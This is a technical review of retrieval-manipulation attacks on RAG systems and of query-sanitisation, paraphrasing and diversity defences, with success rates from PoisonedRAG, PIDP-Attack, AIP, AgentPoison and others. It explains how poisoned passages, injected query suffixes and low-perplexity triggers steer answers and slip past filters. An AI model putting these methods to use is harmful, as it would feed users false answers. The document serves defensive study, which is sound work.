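# Query sanitisation and result diversity as defences against retrieval manipulation in RAG systems

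## How retrieval is manipulated and where the two defences act

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers each question by fetching a few passages from a searchable collection of texts, called the corpus, and having a language model write an answer from them. This gives the model access to facts newer or more specialised than its training data, and developers use it for customer support, medical and financial assistants, and web search. Because the answer depends on which passages the system fetches, someone who can change that selection can steer the answer without touching the model. Steering the answer in this way is called retrieval manipulation.

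Two defences are meant to limit retrieval manipulation. Before the search, query sanitisation removes or neutralises suspect parts of the query, or rewrites the query. Result-diversity enforcement limits how similar the retrieved passages can be to one another, or how many can come from the same source.

### From query to answer

A RAG system has three parts: the corpus, a retriever that ranks passages against the query, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, divide the process into eight steps, which reduce to six:

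1. Indexing. An embedding model turns every passage into an embedding, a vector of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in advance.
2. Query embedding. When a query arrives, the system turns it into a vector too.
3. Scoring. The retriever computes a similarity score between the query vector and the passage vectors.
4. Selection. The retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores, the top-k. Five and ten are common values of k in the research.
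5. Prompt assembly. The system puts the query and the top-k into one prompt, together with its standing instructions.
6. Generation. The generator writes the answer from that prompt.

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the whole process in two lines:

R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) over all passages Dᵢ in D

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

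Here q is the query, D the corpus, E the embedding model, σ the similarity score, F the generator, P the instructions and y the answer. The corpus enters the second line only through R(q, D), so the generator uses only k passages, however large the corpus is, and an attacker competes for those k places.

Two similarity scores are standard. The dot product of vectors a and b multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results: a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … . Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), so that only direction counts. The choice can reverse a ranking. Take a query at (1, 1), one passage at (1, 1) and another at (3, 1). The dot products are 2 and 4, which puts the second passage first; the cosines are 1 and about 0.89, which puts it last. (If the embedding model outputs only vectors of length one, the two scores coincide.)

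With a dot-product retriever, an attacker can therefore raise a passage's rank through the length of its vector as well as the direction. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found the dot product easier to exploit than cosine similarity, mainly for attackers who can read the retriever's parameters. Attacks still succeed against cosine similarity, as the results below show. Some retrievers don't use embeddings and instead score passages by the words they share with the query, usually with the BM25 formula. Hybrid retrievers merge the two kinds of ranking.

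### Entry through the corpus

Most published attacks work by planting text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, classified 64 attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. They counted 42 that act on the corpus and 5 on the query, the ranking or the retriever. Nearly all the rest try to extract private data.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the base case for corpus poisoning. The attacker picks a question, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook", then inserts a few passages into the corpus. This requires write access to something the system ingests, such as a Wikipedia page, a website or a company's document store. The attacker must know the question in advance but cannot read the corpus or query the generator. The attacker also has no access to the retriever in the black-box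 version, but can read its parameters in the white-box version, which is realistic wherever the operator uses a public embedding model.

A poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it in the top-k (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the generator to the false answer (the generation condition). The two can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question will rank highly but won't lead the generator to the false answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, one to match the question and one to make the false claim. In the black-box version, the matching part is the target question itself.

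They compared the effect of each part alone with the effect of both together. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, copies of the question alone filled the whole top five but produced the false answer for only 3% of questions. The false account alone took about half the places and succeeded for 69%. Both parts together took 96% of the places and succeeded for 97%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the false account alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A false text that stays on topic may already be similar enough to the question to be retrieved, which leaves no copied wording for a defence to disrupt.

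The main results date from 2024 and used models of that time. With five poisoned passages per question, k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of target questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of Bing searches. Switching the retriever from dot product to cosine similarity raised these rates slightly, to 99%, 100% and 93%. A larger corpus gave little protection, and the attack still succeeded for 95% of the Natural Questions targets when the corpus held 21 million Wikipedia passages.

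Zhang and colleagues later ran the same code with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and measured success rates of 62% and 64% on Natural Questions for the black-box and white-box versions. The drop came chiefly from a change in the model that wrote the false passages, not from better defences. Poisoned passages still made up 96% of the top five, and the success rate rose by about 20 percentage points when the stronger GPT-4.1 wrote them.

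Two further results bear on diversity. When Zou and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved, the attack's success rate was very high once more than three were poisoned and lower when most were clean. Zhang and colleagues found that adding five passages supporting the right answer to each question cut the black-box attack's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding thirty cut it to 3%. This test somewhat overstates the protection, since each added passage began with the target question and so had the same ranking advantage as the poison. Still, both results suggest that the generator tends to follow whatever fills most of its context.

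### Entry through the query, alone or with the corpus

An attacker who controls the query can manipulate retrieval without changing the corpus. *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that puts a short computed prefix in front of the user's question. The prefix moves the query's vector towards a wrong passage and away from the right one, until the wrong passage enters the top-k and the right one drops out. The attacker must know both passages and have white-box access to the embedding model to obtain gradients, but does not need to know the rest of the corpus. *DeRAG* (2025) describes a similar attack that needs no gradients and uses a suffix to change which evidence the retriever returns.

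Controlling the query is difficult because a user who types a hostile string mostly misleads himself. The attacker has to alter another person's query before it reaches the retriever, for instance through a compromised browser plugin, a proxy or a service that rewrites requests. An attacker who controls only the query is also limited to passages already in the corpus, so the attack cannot retrieve support for a falsehood if no passage supports it.

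Attacks that use both entry points remove that limit. The attacker plants passages and also makes queries retrieve them. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed suffix to every query so that the system retrieves a handful of planted passages. The attacker need not know what the user asked.

The added text can look like ordinary, helpful advice. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *AIP*, hide the query half of the attack in an instructional prompt, a reusable template that developers copy from public sites and attach to every user query. When a query mentions a chosen subject, the template and query together match the planted documents; on other subjects the system behaves normally. The attacker needs a small sample of the clean documents and has to get the template adopted and the planted documents ingested, but never changes what the user types. The attack succeeded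 in up to 95% of cases. A sanitiser that inspects only what the user typed will miss text that the application adds afterwards, so it has to inspect the complete string that goes to the embedding model.

### Known questions, trigger words and arbitrary queries

Attacks also differ in which queries they are meant to affect, and this does not follow from the entry point.

PoisonedRAG aims at known questions. The attacker writes separate passages for each one, which makes the match close and the reach narrow.

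Trigger-activated attacks stay dormant until a query contains a chosen word or phrase. If the trigger is an artificial string, somebody has to insert it into the query, which gives a sanitiser something foreign to remove. But users will supply a natural term such as a company's name themselves, and no sanitiser can delete it without changing the question. Published success rates for these attacks deserve some caution. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on Natural Questions, each meant to make the system refuse to answer. AgentPoison, which searches for an effective trigger string, succeeded in 99% of cases. BadRAG and Phantom, which use triggers fixed beforehand, succeeded in 35% and 0%, both well below the rates originally reported.

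The third aim is to affect any query, or any query about a broad topic. Tran and colleagues describe UniC-RAG, which groups a sample of likely queries by similarity and prepares a small shared set of passages to cover the groups. Its reach depends on how well the sample represents what people ask. Attacks that target a wider range of queries tend to be less effective at changing the answers. When Zou and colleagues tried an older attack that plants meaningless strings to match all kinds of questions, the strings made up 99% of the top five results but produced the attacker's answer for only 1% of questions.

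Research on defence has concentrated on attacks whose targets the attacker knows beforehand. In one survey, 31 of the 64 attacks aim at queries or records the attacker does not know beforehand, but only 2 of the 56 defences address such attacks.

### Where sanitisation and diversity enforcement act

Query sanitisation works just before step 2, on the text that will become the query vector. Result-diversity enforcement works inside step 4. It usually needs over-fetching, in which the retriever returns more candidates than the generator will use, perhaps fifty, and a further rule picks the final k. Neither defence removes poisoned text from the corpus, so each has to succeed again on every query.

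Sanitisation assumes that the attack depends on the exact query. This clearly holds when an attacker has added a string to the query, because removing the string lets the retriever rank passages against what the user asked. The assumption is weaker for poisoned passages written to match a question. Rewording the question is meant to stop it matching passages fitted to the original wording, but Zou and colleagues measured attack success rates of 79% to 93% after paraphrasing the questions.

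Part of the reason is that a rough match is often enough. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the query the attacker knows. They used 162 long queries from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, and a hybrid retriever that returned ten documents. When five planted documents contained only two randomly chosen query terms, about a fifth of the usable terms on average, at least one reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four terms, the figure was 89.5%. A faithful rewording generally has to keep a question's names and technical terms, which leaves a good deal for such documents to match. The experiment tested only retrieval, so it does not show how often a generator's answers would have followed the planted documents.

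Diversity enforcement assumes that poisoned passages resemble each other or come from the same source, and that they crowd out the rest. PoisonedRAG fits this fairly well, since its five passages for a question argue for the same false answer and, in the black-box version, open with the same sentence. A rule that admits only one of them and gives the other four places to clean passages would reduce the poisoned passages from a majority of the results to a minority.

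The rule cannot keep that one passage out. In tests by Sung and colleagues, a single planted document containing the full query reached the top ten for every SciFact query. Planting five such documents could not raise that rate, but the extra documents displaced genuine evidence, reducing the share of queries that still had any in the top ten from 65% to 55%.

A second difficulty is that correct passages about the same fact also resemble each other, and a supply of such passages protected the system in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A rule based only on similarity will thin out both correct and malicious passages. An attacker can also avoid planting similar passages. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) gives the passages of one attack different evidential roles, and *SilentRetrieval* (2026) compares attacks that plant a single document.

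### Measures of attack and defence

Attack success rate (ASR) is the number of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer, divided by the number of targeted questions. Papers differ in how they count these answers. Zou and colleagues count any output that contains the false answer as a substring; checking by hand gave 98% instead of 97% for PaLM 2 and 87% instead of 92% for GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues use a language model as the judge. *Divide and Doubt* counts an attack as failed if the output also contains the correct answer. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come only from how success is counted. The system can also answer incorrectly when an attack fails. In the re-test on Natural Questions, 62% of answers were the attacker's, 27% were correct, and 11% were neither.

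The share of poison in the top-k, which many papers call precision, is the number of poisoned passages among the k, divided by k. With a budget of N poisoned passages, it cannot exceed N/k, so five poisoned passages can fill at most half of a top ten. A related measure, exposure, is the share of queries with at least one poisoned passage in the top-k. Both measure only the retriever, and a defence can improve either one without changing the ASR.

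Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers when there is no attack. Zou and colleagues measured it at 70% on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO. It must be reported with every ASR, because a system that refuses all questions has an ASR of zero against false answers. Studies that evaluate only retrieval report a ranking score instead, commonly nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten.

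A defence's false-positive rate is the fraction of the legitimate passages or queries it examines that it wrongly removes or alters. The same rate can cause very different losses. A filter with a 1% rate would delete about 26,800 good passages if run once over the 2.68 million in the Natural Questions corpus. Applied to fifty candidates per query, it would remove an average of one good passage every two queries for as long as the system runs. Where attacks are rare, nearly every query is legitimate, so users will mostly notice the defence through these errors.

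## Removing injected text from incoming queries

Query sanitisation is best suited to attacks that add text to the user's question. PIDP-Attack, published in March 2026, for example, relies on a suffix that steers every query towards planted passages.

### An attack that depends on added text

The planted passages open with the attacker's target question and argue for a false answer. The suffix contains the same question and an instruction to answer it, so it moves the query's vector towards the planted passages and directs the generator away from what the user asked.

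Wang and colleagues tested PIDP-Attack on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with eight language models, five planted passages and k = 5. Its attack success rate averaged 98.1%, against 92% for PoisonedRAG. This lead is uncertain because they used only one target question per dataset and mention other models, excluded from the average, on which PIDP-Attack did worse than PoisonedRAG. Still, PIDP-Attack used the same five passages for every query in a dataset, whereas PoisonedRAG needs new passages for each question. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two planted passages were enough for success rates above 95% with the Llama and Qwen models. On MS-MARCO, the rate rose from about 30% with one passage to over 90% with five.

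Wang and colleagues write that stripping anomalous suffixes from queries would make PIDP-Attack harder. They did not test this, and they leave perplexity-based detection and query rewriting to future work. No later paper appears to have tested stripping against the attack either. The argument for stripping therefore depends on how the attack works, which a small calculation can show.

Let u be the vector of the user's question and s the vector of the added text. Suppose both have length one and are orthogonal, so that u · s = 0, and suppose the embedding model gives the combined query the vector

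q = (u + s) / √2

A poisoned passage has similarity 0.9 to s and 0 to u. A clean passage has similarity 0.8 to u and 0 to s. Their scores are

poisoned: 0.9 / √2 ≈ 0.64

clean: 0.8 / √2 ≈ 0.57

The poisoned passage ranks first. Once the sanitiser strips the added text, the query is u alone, and the scores become 0 and 0.8.

Stripping can work even if some of the injected text survives. If the surviving text has weight b against a weight of 1 for the question, a poisoned passage with a similarity of 0.9 to that text outranks a clean passage with a similarity of 0.8 to the question only when 0.9b > 0.8, or b > 0.89. The threshold is lower if the system retrieves five passages (k = 5), because the poisoned passage then only has to beat the fifth-best clean one. If that passage has a similarity of 0.4 to the question, b > 0.44 is enough. Questions that the corpus covers well are therefore easier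 to protect than obscure ones, since their fifth-best clean passage is more similar to the question.

Real embedding models don't add vectors in this way, and unrelated texts rarely have a similarity of exactly zero, but the example does show the harm a mistake can do. Suppose s is an error message the user pasted in, and the passage with similarity 0.9 is the manual page explaining it. Stripping s removes the right passage from first place and reduces its score to zero. The vectors are the same whether s is an error message or an attack, so the sanitiser needs some other evidence that the text is hostile.

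### The procedure

1. Normalise the characters. An attacker can hide words from a detector by swapping a Latin letter for a Cyrillic one that looks the same, or by putting an invisible zero-width space inside a word. The Unicode standard's NFKC form converts full-width letters and ligatures to ordinary ones. It leaves Cyrillic look-alikes and zero-width spaces alone, so these need rules of their own. The indexed passages should go through the same conversion, or word-based retrieval will lose matches. The step is cheap: *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web content, puts it at under 0.5% of total response time. It also lowered attack success less than cleaning the pages' markup did.

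2. Cap the length. This limits how much an attacker can add and how much work the later steps have to do. Cutting the query off at the limit is a poor way to enforce it, since that keeps a hostile prefix and may delete the end of a real question. An over-long query should go to step 5 instead. A cap does nothing against short additions, and some trigger strings are a single token (a word or piece of a word).

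3. Look for appended instructions and abrupt changes of topic. The sanitiser splits the query into sentences or similar segments. A classifier scores each segment for how much it resembles an instruction aimed at the model, and a second check compares the segments' embeddings and marks any segment with little similarity to the rest. PIDP-Attack's suffix should show both signs. The template in AIP, the attack that hides its query half in reusable prompt text, may show neither, because it looks like helpful advice on the right subject. For text that the application itself adds, comparing it with an approved copy is a more reliable check than classifying it.

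4. Remove suspected trigger tokens. The usual signal is that they are improbable where they stand.

5. Strip, reject or ask. Stripping suits a suspect part that separates cleanly and leaves a complete question behind. If nothing usable remains, the system has to reject the query. In doubtful cases it can show the user the text it is about to search with. A user whose proxy added a suffix will then see a sentence they did not write, although a compromised browser plugin could hide it from them. An automated pipeline has nobody to ask, so it should log what it removed.

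The order matters because the detectors in steps 3 and 4 work on characters and words, and disguised characters can defeat them.

The closest published test of step 3 used retrieved text rather than queries. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) split passages into segments and deleted each segment that a classifier scored as an injection at a threshold of 0.5. Across seventeen injection types and six models, sanitising passages made the models follow planted instructions less often and kept most of the legitimate text, though some failures remained. A query gives a classifier less text to work with than a passage does, and losing one sentence from it does more harm.

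### Separate text for retrieval and generation

Arzanipour and colleagues describe a standard pipeline that uses the same query text for the search and the generator's prompt, but a system that sanitises queries should keep two versions.

The retriever needs little more than the subject of the question. A request for a two-sentence answer in French does not help the search, so deleting it from the retrieval text does little harm, but the generator needs it. Keeping separate versions of the query for the retriever and the generator also limits the damage when the sanitiser makes a mistake. If it removes a pasted error message from the retrieval text, the generator still receives the message, though it may not receive the right manual page.

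However, the generator can't simply be given the raw query. Wang and colleagues ran two control experiments with three models and no planted passages. They counted a response as a success for the attack if it contained the false answer or a keyword from the target question. In the first experiment, they turned retrieval off and sent the altered query to the model. The attack never succeeded on Natural Questions or MS-MARCO, but on HotpotQA it succeeded in 74% of cases with one model. In the second, they used the altered query to retrieve passages from a clean corpus. For Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, the success rate rose from 0% to 90%.

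The second result shows that added text can distort answers through retrieval alone, so the search text is worth cleaning even where nobody has poisoned the corpus. The 74% is a reason to remove clearly hostile instructions from the generator's version too. Wang and colleagues did not test the most relevant combination, a clean search text with the suffix still in the generator's prompt. Until someone does, the cautious design is to edit the search text freely, edit the generator's text only where the evidence is strong, and mark any doubtful part as quoted material so that the prompt doesn't present it as a trusted instruction.

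### Trigger strings and perplexity

Step 4 usually relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. For a query of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Strings that come out of an optimisation procedure often look like gibberish and have high perplexity. To find the tokens responsible, the sanitiser deletes each token in turn, recomputes the perplexity, and removes the tokens whose deletion lowers it by more than a set amount.

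The size of that drop depends on the query's length. If nine of a query's ten tokens have a −log p of 3 and the other has a −log p of 12, the perplexity is e^3.9, about 49. Deleting the odd token lowers it to e^3, about 20, if the other values stay the same. In a query of a hundred tokens with one equally odd token, the deletion only lowers the perplexity from 22 to 20. A fixed cut-off that catches a trigger in a short query will therefore miss the same trigger in a long one, unless the sanitiser checks the query in short windows.

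An attacker can also evade perplexity filters by using a trigger made of probable text. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks agents, which are language models that plan and take actions, by planting examples in the store of past examples they retrieve from. The method searches for a trigger that moves any query containing it to a small region of the embedding space, away from normal queries and close to the planted examples. The search also penalises improbable text. For an autonomous-driving agent, this penalty lowered the perplexity of the altered queries from 36.6 to 14.8, and Chen and colleagues could not separate them from normal queries by perplexity.

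With a perplexity filter in place, AgentPoison still achieved its final aim in 47% of tests on the driving agent and 61% on a question-answering agent. Without a defence, the rates were 55% to 60% and 59% to 73%, depending on the models. Rephrasing the whole query did no better than the filter. On the driving agent, the same filter cut the success of GCG, an older method that ignores readability, from around 40% to 5%. The filter accepts or rejects whole queries, so these results are only indirect evidence about deleting single tokens. But deletion also relies on perplexity, which AgentPoison's optimisation reduces.

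Damaging the trigger without finding all of it is also unreliable. When Chen and colleagues inserted three random letters into the trigger, the share of driving queries for which every retrieved example was poisoned fell from about 80% to 47%. The same change brought no reduction on the question-answering agent.

### Ordinary words as triggers

In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) used triggers that people type anyway, such as "iPhone", "Netflix" and "LeBron James". They planted one document in a corpus of more than 8 million MS-MARCO passages and tested it on questions that naturally contained the trigger. The document failed to reach the top five results for 0% to 10.7% of questions, depending on the trigger. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how BadRAG can cover a whole topic by collecting words associated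 with it, such as "Governor" and "Red States" for the Republican Party, and tailoring its passages to queries that contain them.

A perplexity filter would not flag "Netflix" in the query "How do I cancel my Netflix subscription?", because the name is a likely word in that position. If the sanitiser deletes it anyway, the query becomes how to cancel a subscription, and the retriever returns passages about gyms and newspapers. The name connects the query to both the planted document and the genuine help page, so removing it loses both. Replacing it with "a streaming service" causes the same loss, though less obviously.

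Zhang and colleagues re-tested BadRAG and Phantom and found low success rates, so the threat is smaller than it first appeared, but the attacks that do succeed are no easier for a query sanitiser to detect. Checking the corpus for planted documents is more promising. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a document that only repeated the trigger never reached the top five results, so they had to add a computed string, which a corpus check might detect.

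### What filters do to legitimate queries

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often detectors flag harmless prompts. They tested three detectors they had trained, four ready-made ones, and a list of keyword rules for comparison. All the prompts were in English. The three detectors they trained had false-positive rates of 1.2% to 5.1% on ordinary harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim also assembled 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and model behaviour. The table shows the false-positive rate on this set beside the F1 score on the ordinary test set. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

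| Detector | F1, ordinary test set | False positives, security-related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3, trained for the test | 0.988 | 38% |
| DistilBERT, trained for the test | 0.983 | 47% |
| Word-frequency model, trained for the test | 0.966 | 41% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15% |
| Keyword rules | 0.067 | 23% |

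These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the error rates in the last column are closer to what a help desk for software or security staff might see than to those of a typical service. The two detectors with the lowest false-positive rates caught fewer than half of the attacks. The keyword rules did particularly badly, catching 3.5% of attacks while flagging nearly a quarter of the harmless prompts.

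Moving the threshold did not solve the problem. On the part of the set drawn from public collections, none of the three trained detectors could keep F1 at 0.95 or above with a false-positive rate of 10% or less. The lowest average false-positive rate any of them reached was 23%. Training on additional harmless examples nearly eliminated the errors on prompts Shire and Kim wrote, but much of the error on the public ones remained.

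This affects the choice in step 5. It would be better to ask the user about queries with high scores, or to strip the suspect part from the search text only, than to reject those queries and ask only about those with middle scores. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 32% of the harmless security-related prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, which leaves about 5% in between. If the filter asked only about middle scores, few wrongly suspected users would get the chance to explain.

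Automatic rejection is even harder to justify when attacks are rare. If one query in a thousand is an attack and the filter catches every attack, a 1.2% false-positive rate still produces about twelve false alarms for each attack caught.

Error rates also vary with subject and format. Two of the trained detectors flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, though DistilBERT's figure varied widely between training runs. Both flagged 3% or less of harmless medical, financial and program-code texts. However, DistilBERT also missed more than half of the attacks phrased in programming vocabulary. When Shire and Kim wrapped harmless security-related prompts in JSON, padded them with other text or gave them an official-looking prefix, the trained detectors flagged 78% to 81% of them.

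A sanitiser that inspects the complete string may flag the application's own template as injected text. It can avoid this by checking the template against its approved copy and classifying only the rest.

Other tests found lower false-positive rates on easier material. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in injection attacks. The set includes programming questions and some prompts in Chinese and Russian. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several safety classifiers on it. Granite's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% for prompts with one such word to 10.6% for prompts with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from 0% to 3.5% (only four prompts). Two other classifiers flagged none. For retrieved passages, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 5.7% with a full set of defences. Most of those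 false positives were technical documentation that contains instructions.

None of these figures isolates product codes or pasted error messages, so an operator will have to measure those on real traffic. The ways in which they can go wrong are fairly predictable:

- A rule that undoes number-for-letter disguises will turn the part number B00T5 into BOOTS.
- NFKC turns 10² into 102.
- Deleting every zero-width character misspells Persian words, which use one of them to separate parts of a word.
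- Variable names and error codes are improbable tokens, so a perplexity rule will tend to delete the part of a technical query that identifies the problem.
- A Spanish question followed by an English error message can look like an abrupt change of topic.
- "Why does the installer tell me to turn off my antivirus?" contains an instruction because the user is asking about one.

Exempting code blocks, quotations and known product-code patterns from deletion would prevent much of this damage. Attackers could also put hostile text in these exempt passages, so the filter should still inspect them.

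### When there is nothing to strip

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker leaves the user's question unaltered and writes a poisoned passage whose embedding is close to the question's. If that passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and the best clean passage has 0.8, the poisoned passage ranks first both before and after sanitisation. The black-box version copies the question into the passage, so the only matching text a sanitiser could remove from the query is the question itself.

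Applying the perplexity test to passages instead of queries does not reliably help. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) ran a perplexity threshold on PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions, and it missed all of them, with or without the copied question. The same method missed only 6% of the poisoned passages they generated for a medical corpus, so its success depends heavily on the corpus and on the model that wrote the poison. The remaining option on the query side is to reword the legitimate question.

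## Rewording the query before retrieval

Query paraphrasing rewords the user's question without changing its meaning, and the system searches with the new version. Zou and colleagues give the example of turning "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" into "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?" The aim is to push passages tailored to the original wording out of the top-k. The sanitiser does not have to detect anything, so it can paraphrase even queries that contain no hostile text.

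In most published tests it made little difference. The main exception is an attack that depends on a computed string inside the query itself.

### Three versions of the procedure

In the simplest version, a language model writes one paraphrase and the retriever searches with it. In the second, the model writes several and one is picked at random, so that an attacker can't know the final wording in advance. This only helps if the attack depends on the exact wording. *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested the second version with five paraphrases from GPT-4o.

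The third version, multi-query retrieval, searches with every paraphrase, usually along with the original question, and merges the rankings. A common way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each passage d the score

RRF(d) = Σᵢ 1 / (c + rᵢ(d))

where rᵢ(d) is the passage's rank in the i-th list and c is a constant, usually 60. A list that doesn't contain the passage adds nothing. Because the formula uses ranks and ignores similarity scores, it can also combine retrievers whose scores are on different scales.

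Suppose a system searches with four wordings and keeps twenty passages for each. A poisoned passage that ranks first for the original question and appears in no other list scores 1/61, about 0.016. A clean passage that ranks fifth in all four lists scores 4/65, about 0.062, and so outranks it. But a poisoned passage that ranks first, second, third and fourth in the four lists scores about 0.064 and still outranks the clean one. Fusion therefore favours passages that match all the wordings, whether clean or poisoned, over those that match only one.

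Simply pooling the results is riskier. If a poisoned passage had a 17% chance of reaching the top five for each wording, and the four searches were independent, it would appear in at least one of them 53% of the time. Paraphrases return similar results, so the real increase would be smaller, but each extra search still gives the attacker another chance. None of the experiments described below merged rankings, so they don't show how well fusion works against poisoning.

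### Why poisoned passages usually keep their rank

Developers train embedding-based (dense) retrievers to give a question and the passages that answer it similar vectors. Questions that share an answer therefore tend to have similar vectors, even when worded differently. This is how a search for "heart attack" can find a page about myocardial infarction. For the same reason, a poisoned passage written for one wording of a question will usually match another.

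A short calculation shows how far rewording can change a ranking. Let q be the vector of the original question, q′ that of the reworded one, p that of a poisoned passage and c that of a clean one, all of length one. The poisoned passage's lead under the original wording is

m = q · p − q · c = q · (p − c)

After rewording, the lead becomes

q′ · (p − c) = m + (q′ − q) · (p − c)

The last term can't be lower than −‖q′ − q‖ · ‖p − c‖, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The poisoned passage is therefore certain to stay ahead if

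m > ‖q′ − q‖ · ‖p − c‖

For vectors of length one, the distance between a and b is √(2 − 2cos(a, b)). If the two wordings of the query have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the two passages have a cosine similarity of 0.7, the distances are about 0.316 and 0.775. Their product is about 0.245, so a rewording this close to the original cannot reverse the ranking of the two passages if their original scores differ by more than 0.245.

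This worst case happens only if rewording moves the query in exactly the direction that most reduces the poisoned passage's lead. If the query moved in a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, the lead would typically change by about 0.245/√768, or 0.009. Paraphrases don't move queries at random, so the real change may be larger. If a poisoned passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and the best clean passage has 0.8, the lead is 0.1. The bound doesn't guarantee that this lead will survive, but rewording would have to cause about 40% of the worst-case change to erase it.

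With k = 5, the poisoned passage also needs to outrank only the fifth-best clean passage, and its lead over that passage is larger than its lead over the best one.

A rewriter could move the query further. At a cosine similarity of 0.8 between the two wordings, the bound doubles to 0.49. But the inequality applies to any two passages, so a rewording that can overturn a poisoned passage's lead can also overturn a correct passage's lead over an irrelevant one. A larger change is also more likely to alter the question's meaning.

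### PoisonedRAG after rewording

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question. For each paraphrase, they retrieved five passages and had the generator answer it. The poisoned passages were still those written for the original wording. The attack's average success rate over the five paraphrases is the rate an operator could expect from choosing one at random.

| Dataset | Attack version | ASR, original → reworded | Poison in top five, original → reworded |
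|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | black-box | 97% → 87% | 96% → 83% |
| Natural Questions | white-box | 97% → 93% | 100% → 94% |
| HotpotQA | black-box | 99% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| HotpotQA | white-box | 94% → 86% | 100% → 100% |
| MS-MARCO | black-box | 91% → 79% | 89% → 70% |
| MS-MARCO | white-box | 90% → 81% | 94% → 80% |

The last column shows how rewording the query affected retrieval. On MS-MARCO, the average number of poisoned passages in the black-box test fell from about 4.5 to 3.5 out of five, which is still a majority. On HotpotQA, the retriever returned only poisoned passages with either wording. The drop of 6 to 8 points in attack success there must have come from the generator, which received a reworded question with the same poisoned evidence. A system that searches with the paraphrase but gives the generator the original question might lose even that small benefit.

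### Thirteen attacks compared

Zhang and colleagues included paraphrasing among the seven defences in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench (RSB). GPT-4o-mini reworded each question once, and the system used the new wording for both retrieval and generation. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the answers. The retriever was Contriever, a widely used dense model, with cosine similarity and k = 5. The table shows attack success rates in per cent before and after rewording.

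| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62 → 62 | 81 → 79 | 81 → 73 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64 → 63 | 79 → 80 | 78 → 65 |
| AGGD | 51 → 60 | 82 → 78 | 63 → 59 |
| Planted instruction, black-box | 94 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 90 → 87 |
| Planted instruction, white-box | 97 → 94 | 100 → 99 | 93 → 78 |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 89 → 96 | 100 → 99 | 76 → 77 |
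| CorruptRAG-AK | 88 → 83 | 99 → 99 | 96 → 88 |
| Jamming, planted instruction | 85 → 88 | 100 → 100 | 68 → 50 |
| Jamming, model-written text | 87 → 97 | 95 → 96 | 62 → 57 |
| Jamming, optimised text | 59 → 55 | 69 → 73 | 35 → 23 |
| AgentPoison | 99 → 48 | 100 → 25 | 100 → 32 |
| BadRAG | 35 → 34 | 30 → 12 | 6 → 25 |
| Phantom | 0 → 30 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 22 |

The first seven attacks are meant to produce a particular false answer, and the other six are meant to make the system refuse to answer. AGGD is a variant of white-box PoisonedRAG with a more efficient search. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so a difference of a few points is only a few questions.

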